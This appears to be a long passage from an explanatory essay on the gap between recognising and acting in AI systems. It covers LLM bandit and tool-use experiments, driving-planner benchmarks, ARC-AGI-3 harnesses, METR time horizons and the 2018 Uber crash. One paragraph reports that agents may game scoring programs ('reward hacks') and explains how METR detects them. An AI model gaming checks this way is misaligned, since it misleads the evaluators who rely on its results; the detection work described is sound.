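Nam and colleagues also cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning is enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not fix the problem in their smaller models. Adding conversations with artificial mistakes to the training made the models 43% to 60% better in such conversations than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Pomerleau applied the same principle when he added shifted road pictures to his training data.

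The habit also appears when models use tools. Sinha and colleagues read records of agents' failed runs and judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved something similar, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. A programmer can delete the failed call from the text, but that also deletes the error message explaining what went wrong.

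Long texts can weaken reasoning even when they contain no errors. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding extra material to the prompt made models reason more briefly and check themselves less often. Inserting the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered part of the lost accuracy.

### Stating the right choice and taking another

A classifier only has to give the right answer, but a controller also has to act on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how often models give the right answer without acting on it, using a game in which a model presses one of several buttons 50 times. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the model has to find the best button while collecting as much reward as it can.

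A good method for this is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. A common version gives each button the value

average payment so far + √(2 · log t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number on that button. The player presses the button with the highest value. Suppose one button has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses, and another has paid 0.3 on its only press. Their values are 1.19 and 2.49, so the player should try the second again. A button that nobody has pressed comes before all others. The square root is a reward for probing, in the sense of dual control.

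Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the values and act on them. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

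The models tried only a quarter of the ten buttons in 50 presses when they didn't write out their reasoning, while the larger ones tried 65% when they did. When one button appeared many times in the record, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed it 96% of the time, however poor its rewards, compared with 14% for the largest model.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on the rewards they received. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and it copied a button that had appeared up to ten times in a row 35% of the time instead of 70%. Giving it a bonus point for pressing a new button during training helped further. The same approach raised its average score at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. The evidence that training closes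 the knowing-doing gap is less direct, because they had measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, which was not one of the two they trained.

Imitation worked too. Models trained to copy 32,000 games played by the UCB method did about as well as the method itself. So a model trained only by classification can explore properly if its examples show exploration, and the training method alone can't explain the difference between the stages. Web text presumably contains few examples of someone repeatedly testing buttons to learn which is best.

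Newer models still show a gap between judging and acting, though its form varies. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task needed, and separately observed which tools they used. On tasks that needed outside tools, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 99% for judging and 57% for acting, while the reasoning version scored 98% and 97%. Reasoning didn't help everywhere. On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 judged this correctly 94% of the time but refrained from using any only 59% of the time.

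The opposite failure occurs in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found models that listed the correct cancer treatment in their reasoning but then requested more information instead of recommending it. This gap between stating and acting was small for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (3.1%), but only because it recommended treatments more readily, often the wrong ones. Not every such gap is a fault, since withholding an answer can be better when a mistake would be serious, as Chow showed for character readers.

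Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, measured estimation and control separately. Each model ran the ordering for an imaginary electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as congestion at the port, changed by chance and showed only in unreliable reports. Every week the model explained what it believed was happening and placed an order. For comparison, a program calculated the probabilities of the hidden conditions from the same reports and chose orders by simulating possible futures. The score was

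skill = (cost of a simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the program)

The simple rule ignored the reports and topped up the stock to a fixed level. In one case, costs were $9,101 with the rule, $6,932 with the program and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave Claude a skill of 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
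| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models were about equally good at identifying problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse than a rule that made no attempt to detect problems. These two failed in opposite ways. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was blocked but stopped ordering because it had plenty of goods on the way, even though those goods were stuck behind the blockage. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with so many expensive measures that it was still paying for them after the canal reopened.

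Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie in control. That may be premature, since naming a problem provides only a label. A good order also depends on how long the port is likely to stay blocked, just as the decision to lift a stone depends on the probability that it is a diamond. The comparison program had those probabilities and the exact rules by which conditions changed, while the models had only an outline of the rules. Each model also played each case only once.

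### Choosing at random

Some of the gap comes from the way models choose. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a model draws tokens at random, but an agent sometimes needs to draw actions at random with particular probabilities. They asked Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who strikes the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against a guard who chooses this way, but succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

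The same paper compares models before and after the later stages of training. Asked for a random digit without any reasoning, the finished Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while the version with only pretraining gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the later training amplifies the bias. The two training objectives would explain this, because cross-entropy is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, while a reward for correct answers is highest when all the probability goes to one of the best answers. Only the drift penalty limits that concentration.

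Several of these failures have simple remedies outside the model. Strong models could make properly random choices when given a random number. Gemma 2 nearly matched UCB when a program first made it try every button. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends having an ordinary interpreter run the algorithm when a model writes a correct one but fails to follow it.

### Predictor, simulator or system to be steered

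Describing a language model as a predictor fits its pretraining and helps explain why errors lead to more errors. The description fits less well after reinforcement learning. A model asked for a random digit can then assign one digit a probability of 66%, which is not a good prediction of what people write.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes the model as a simulator of characters. The simulator is the pretrained network together with the procedure that picks tokens, and the helpful assistant is one of many characters it can produce. On this view, wrong sums earlier in the text are evidence that the current character is bad at sums. The view explains how one network can write as both a careful accountant and a careless one, and why it need not share the aims of either. But it explains little about how reliably a character will carry out a task, which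 also depends on the network's abilities.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time and which an engineer can steer. Prompts are the inputs, the network's internal activity is the state, and the text is the output. An engineer can then ask whether any prompt will bring the model to a desired output, whether the outputs reveal the internal state, and whether a small disturbance dies away or grows. In these terms, errors that lead to more errors are a growing disturbance, and clearing the history resets the state.

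Nosrati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the system, people's judgements are the signal, and the learning algorithm is the controller. The model therefore corresponds to the pole in a pole-balancing task, not to the controller. The mathematics of control is harder to apply to language models than the vocabulary. Two numbers are almost enough to describe a leaning pole, while a language model's state has many thousands, and nobody has a short equation for how they change. Stability is also less valuable in a text than in an aircraft, because a model can be perfectly stable and still give the same wrong answer every time.

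The simulator view and the control view overlap when the model has tools. Shanahan and colleagues doubted that a chatbot has full agency, but they noted that the difference between acting and playing a character who acts starts to look moot once the character can send email. An email sent in character gets a reply just as any other email does, and that reply becomes part of the model's next input.

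## How must tests of acting differ from tests of recognising?

A tester can check a classifier's answers against labels, one at a time and in any order. To test a controller, such as a model that sends emails, the tester has to let it act, observe the consequences, and repeat the trial enough times to tell skill from luck. But researchers often scored driving controllers as if they were classifiers, and some of the resulting rankings were nearly the reverse of how well the systems drove.

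### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Suppose the pedestrian detector in a driverless car classifies 10,000 pictures, 100 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 90 | 198 |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 | 9,702 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here (90 + 9,702)/10,000, or 97.9%. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty pictures in which it reports a pedestrian, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.

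Accuracy is a poor guide when one category is rare. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would be right 99% of the time, more often than the detector in the table, but it would miss every pedestrian. Rarity also makes each alarm less likely to be real. In the table, 90 of the 288 alarms are real, or 31%. If only one picture in 1,000 contained a pedestrian, the same detector, with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate, would give about 200 false alarms for every 9 real ones, so only 4% would be real. This matters a great deal for a guard that checks every step an agent takes.

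In real driving data too, overall accuracy can hide large differences in how well networks handle turns. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested networks that classified the driver's action in dashboard-camera video as accelerating, braking, turning left or turning right. The simplest network was right 78.0% of the time overall, but only 32.4% of the time in turns. The best was right 83.3% of the time overall and 50.7% in turns, an improvement of about 5 points overall and 18 in turns. The overall improvement is smaller because most of the video shows a car going straight ahead.

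Separate figures for turns are better than a single average, but they still treat each picture as an independent question.

### What a controller's test has to measure

A controller is best tested on complete runs. The most basic measure is the success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal. Testers also need to add up the errors made along the way, since a car that mounts the pavement twice may still reach its destination. To test recovery, they can start some runs from bad positions or disturb the system partway through, as SRI's experimenters did when they put a box in front of Shakey's door. Asking a system what it would do cannot replace running it, because language models often take a different action from the one they name.

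Repeated runs are necessary because a single success may be luck, but each run takes time. Codevilla and colleagues recorded ten pictures a second from each of three cameras, so an hour of driving gave them 108,000 pictures for measuring steering error. They tested each network's driving on 25 trips. A network that completes 18 of 25 trips has a success rate of 72%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it may be no worse than one that completes 21. Counting the thousands of pictures within each trip wouldn't make this estimate more precise, because pictures from the same trip aren't independent.

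### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla and colleagues tested whether recordings could replace these trips. They trained 45 networks to steer through CARLA, a simulated town, by copying an automated expert that also controlled the speed. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success rate on trips through a new town in new weather.

When error was measured on the usual kind of recording, made with one forward-facing camera on the expert's own path, the correlation between squared error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude, so differences in error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. This figure covers only the half of the results with the lowest error, and leaving out the poor results tends to reduce a correlation. But a designer choosing among several good candidates is also comparing only results with low error.

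Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large mistake in a turn. The mistake was too brief to change the average much, but turning at the wrong moment takes a car off the road.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives in which random noise had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with pictures from two side cameras as well as the forward-facing one. Such recordings test a network on some of the situations its own mistakes could produce, just as Pomerleau's shifted road pictures trained ALVINN on such situations.

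Changing the measure also helped. Sorting each steering angle into left, straight or right and counting the wrong categories gave a correlation of 0.65, even with the ordinary recordings. Small wobbles then don't count as errors, but a turn in the wrong direction does. Surprisingly, adding up errors over several steps, which ought to reveal a steady drift, was no better than taking the average size of the error.

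Codevilla and colleagues also checked how often the network that scored best on a given measure was the best driver in a small group. This was true in 6 of 12 comparisons for squared error, and in 10 for a measure based on the size of each error relative to the correct steering angle. Each network made only 25 trips, so luck may have decided which one counted as the best driver in some comparisons.

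### Two rankings of the same planners

The misleading effect of recordings is even clearer in a study of planners, the programs that choose a car's path. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator gives planners the exact map and the exact positions of other road users, so recognition errors do not affect the results.

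In nuPlan's open-loop test, the planner predicts the car's path over the next 8 seconds and scores well if that path is close to the one the human driver took. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds. Its score depends on progress, comfort, speed and distance from collisions, and a serious fault such as causing a crash usually reduces it to zero. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

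| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (a small network) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (a written rule) | 38 | 77 |

The best planner in one test is close to the bottom in the other, and the worst in the open-loop test is the best driver. The Intelligent Driver Model was more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration by the rule

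acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* a safety margin, while a and δ are constants. Suppose a is 1, δ is 4, the target speed is 15 metres per second and the margin is 20 metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second then speeds up by 0.55 metres per second each second if the gap is 40 metres, and slows down by 0.20 if the gap is 20 metres.

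This rule may put the car in a different lane from the human driver's, which ruins its open-loop score but causes no accident. PDM-Open has the opposite problem. It predicts the human path well from the route's centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles, but when it drives, it extrapolates its own small errors. In one example from Dauner and colleagues, it leaves the road.

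They also built a much better driver by simulating 15 variants of the old rule at every moment and choosing the best. It scored 92 in the closed-loop test, though it chose between variants in much the same way as the benchmark scores driving, which must have helped. Its open-loop score was only 42. They then added a network that corrected its plans beyond the first two seconds. The simulated car follows only the first two seconds of any plan, so the driving stayed the same, but the open-loop score doubled to 84.

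Dauner and colleagues also tested the human recording. It scores 100 in the open-loop test because it is compared with itself. It scores 94 when replayed in the simulator among other recorded vehicles, but only 80 when the other vehicles react to what happens around them, because a recording can't respond when another car does something new.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a similar weakness in tests of planners that use cameras. A planner given only the car's own motion could match the best published results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings. The paper traces this partly to an unbalanced selection of scenes. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second on a straight road, 30 metres further on is an excellent guess for its position three seconds later, even without camera pictures.

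In nuPlan, where the predictions cover 8 seconds, the car's motion and a centre line were enough for a top score, but the motion alone was not. Dauner and colleagues also found that when a network had no centre line, giving it two seconds of the car's past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38.

### Driving tests since 2025

These experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and their planners are now outdated. More recent benchmarks are designed to keep the realism of recordings while testing what happens after a planner makes a mistake. A full closed-loop test of a camera-based planner takes a lot of computation because a computer has to render new images after every action.

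*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids this by drawing pictures of the road in advance, from many positions near the recorded path. The test gives most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's plan would have taken the car, so a planner that drifts to the left is tested on whether it can recover from there. The scores correlated strongly with those from full simulation, and a public benchmark called navhard now uses the method. But nobody had yet compared the scores with performance on real roads. The method also uses human driving to avoid penalising planners unfairly. According to the paper, this could hide important failures, since people don't always drive safely.

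*SimScale* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. It pushes a simulated car off its recorded path and generates an expert's route from the new position, while the surrounding traffic reacts according to the Intelligent Driver Model. This should produce planners that recover better. It also makes testing harder, because a planner trained on one kind of disturbance may do well in a test that uses the same kind and still fail when something different happens.

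### From puzzles to games

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, allow a comparison outside driving. They measure how well people and AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

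ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of passive intelligence. Their puzzles have far too many possible grids to list as categories, so they aren't ordinary classification tasks. But each puzzle has a correct answer that exists in advance, and the solver's answer doesn't affect the next puzzle, so the loop is open. The loop is closed in the games, where the player's actions affect what it faces next.

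In February 2026 the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared a month later, the top score among leading models was 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. A rescoring in April put the best at 0.50%. The ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different models, so the drop does not isolate the difference between recognising and acting.

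Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, took both tests at the same reasoning setting in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives its scores as 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. This is a fairer comparison, but the two percentages measure different things. On ARC-AGI-2, only correctness counts. On ARC-AGI-3, the score for each completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

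with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it receives 25%. A model that finished every level with 1.8 times the baseline number of actions would score about 31%, close to what Opus 5 achieved.

The baseline is also demanding. At launch it was set by the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person wouldn't score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The often-quoted claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game has been solved by at least one person.

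Opus 5 had problems besides inefficiency. The Decoder reported that models had solved only six of the 25 public games by then. It also said that training on similar puzzles might have contributed to the model's improvement. So the games were evidently harder for Opus 5 than the puzzles, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference was due to interaction. The lack of instructions and the need to remember a long series of moves may matter just as much.

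### What the harness keeps

A model's memory depends partly on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. In a game, the harness shows the model each new screen, carries out its moves and determines how much of the past it can still see. The harness matters little when the model answers a puzzle in one go.

OpenAI examined the harness after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible. Hiding old turns helped in the running-total experiment, but in a game it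 removes what the model has discovered about the rules, which the screen doesn't show.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort:

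| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures came from different harnesses.

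Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model, and human players also keep their memories between moves. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

However, a harness can also contain part of the solution. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is the vendor's own result, and a convincing check would use new games that the harness's builders had not seen.

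ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what makes control difficult. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. They are also turn-based, so nothing happens while the model thinks. A near-perfect score is therefore little evidence of how Astra would cope with random disturbances or a moving vehicle.

### Reliability and the length of tasks

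METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how success depends on the length of a task. It times skilled people completing software tasks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

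For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Someone who needs the higher reliability can therefore use the model only for tasks about a tenth as long. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β a number that sets how quickly success declines. The two horizons give a β of about 0.58. The curve then predicts success on 96% of one-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

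If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the formula that Sinha and colleagues used would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, not 27. The difference suggests that some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

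This limits how much retrying helps. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern of results, they would do so on at most about two-thirds, because the agent never completed the others. One attempt per task would give the same average in both cases, so repeated runs are needed to distinguish them.

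The ability to recover from mistakes also affects these measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

METR cautions that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the agent's speed. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR also notes that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the people timed on them were new to the work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including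 self-driving, but with less robust data.

The method also becomes unreliable at both ends of the scale. In May 2026, when METR added its result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few faulty ones. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, and METR's software tasks hardly make sense at that length. METR has since replaced its original tasks with a larger set, and METR (2026) found that the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old uncertainty ranges.

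METR also has to check that runs scored as successful actually completed the task. A classifier can't change the labels its answers are compared with, but an agent with tools may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches the records for such "reward hacks" by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct any wrong scores.

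## Is a machine safer when recognition and action are kept in separate parts?

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with software that recognised objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate steps. The software recorded each step, so investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could work out which steps had gone wrong.

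### The last six seconds

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that at 9:58 p.m., with the street lights on, the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. The woman was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

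| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
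| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its category and earlier positions. The category supplied a likely goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. The software assigned no goal to objects in the category "other" and treated them as stationary.

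Whenever the software changed an object's category, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay still. If her category stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. Judging by the road layout, she walked roughly 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her moving about a metre and a half towards the car's lane, whatever her category.

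At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but did not brake for another full second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over. Uber had introduced it because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

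The operator received no warning when the pause began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software began a plan to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Recognition, action and the connection between them

The recognition software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, although the car's sensors detected her early and the software tracked her until the crash. This error needn't have been fatal, since a car should also avoid a bicycle or a vehicle crossing its path.

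The more damaging fault was in how recognition fed into prediction. Each time the software changed her category, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Even the correct category might not have been enough, because the software had no "crossing the road" goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their speed, which required the category to stay the same for long enough.

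The faults in the action part came last. Besides the one-second pause, Uber's design ruled out hard braking when it could only make a collision less severe. It also limited how fast braking could build up to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed, and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at these limits without the pause would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

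The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had made inattention more likely by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely checked the video of the drivers.

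Separate modules made this analysis possible. If one network had turned the sensor data directly into steering and braking, investigators could still have replayed the data and altered it to see what changed the output, but they wouldn't have found a recorded classification such as "bicycle, standing still".

The modules also let Uber repair specific faults. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The company also removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The new software also recognised her correctly, so the result doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

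However, the division into modules helped cause the crash. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, because each part was working as designed. A test of recognition alone would count a switch from "bicycle" to "other" as one wrong label, and the switch became so harmful only because of how the next module handled it. Modular designs can avoid this, since a recogniser can pass on positions and probabilities as well as a category. The separation principle requires a full estimate of the state, not just the most likely label.

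### What passes between the stages

The crash illustrates both sides of a long dispute about driverless cars. A modular system has separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. An end-to-end system uses a single network trained to drive directly from sensor data.

The main argument against modules is that they lose information. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of an object detector that passes on only a box and a category, without the surrounding scene. The lost information would matter in an incident that Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses as an illustration, where a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear. A list of boxes and open lanes would make the way through look safe, but the sensible choice is to turn round or take another route.

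*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies two more problems: the build-up of errors from stage to stage and mismatched objectives. Training a detector to minimise its average error, for example, may penalise a mistake about a distant parked car as much as one about a child in the road. End-to-end training can correct this, because the driving error determines what the network learns to recognise. But the resulting system is harder to interpret, and therefore harder to debug, verify and guarantee as safe.

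Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, as saying that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Tesla moved to an end-to-end design because it found human values difficult to write as code. For instance, someone who programs a planner by hand has to decide in advance how much passenger discomfort is acceptable to give a cyclist more room.

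### What developers build now

Most of the leading designs now combine the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that the network learns to use. Training can adjust every part of the model in response to driving errors. The model also produces a readable list of objects, their properties and the road layout, which Waymo uses for simulation and for checking the car's plans.

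A readable list doesn't necessarily explain a machine's actions, though. The Tempe car's path predictor worked from the recorded categories, so the records showed what had led to its predictions. But a hybrid may list a pedestrian correctly while its path planner relies on something else in the embeddings.

Waymo uses a separate onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer tests these paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is also based on AI, so it may be too complex to prove correct. It may not be fully independent of the driving model either, because in Waymo's earlier description, the same part of the model generates both the paths and signals for validating them.

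In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end system for the main driving and runs a separate, conventional safety system in parallel. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end side of its driving platform uses Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, while the other side uses safety-certified software for perception and planning.

The British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data isn't enough to make such a network safe, and that it also needs a design that engineers can show to be functionally safe. So the developers disagree more about how separate the safeguards should be than about whether to have them.

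### No like-for-like comparison

None of these developers has published a comparison that would settle which design is safer. Such a comparison would change only the division of the software and keep the car, sensors, roads and training data the same. Kapse also notes the lack of direct comparisons and standard benchmarks. His method for choosing a design uses 12 yes-or-no criteria, and it fully or partly matched the choices made in 7 of 10 existing systems. This result shows how well the method predicts engineers' choices, but it doesn't test whether those choices were safer.

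Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The figure reflects its whole service, including its maps, sensors and choice of cities, and compares Waymo with people rather than another design. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive says purely end-to-end systems failed to meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has published no figures from those trials, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

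Road statistics alone would also take a long time to settle the question. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. Two designs as safe as an average driver would each have two or three deaths in 200 million miles, far too few to reveal a modest difference between them.

### A guard beside the controller

Designers can add a separate safety system that overrules a capable controller, instead of dividing recognition from action. The Volvo in Tempe had a factory-installed emergency braking system of this kind, with its own radar and camera. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

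Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walk. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 cases the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the system also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

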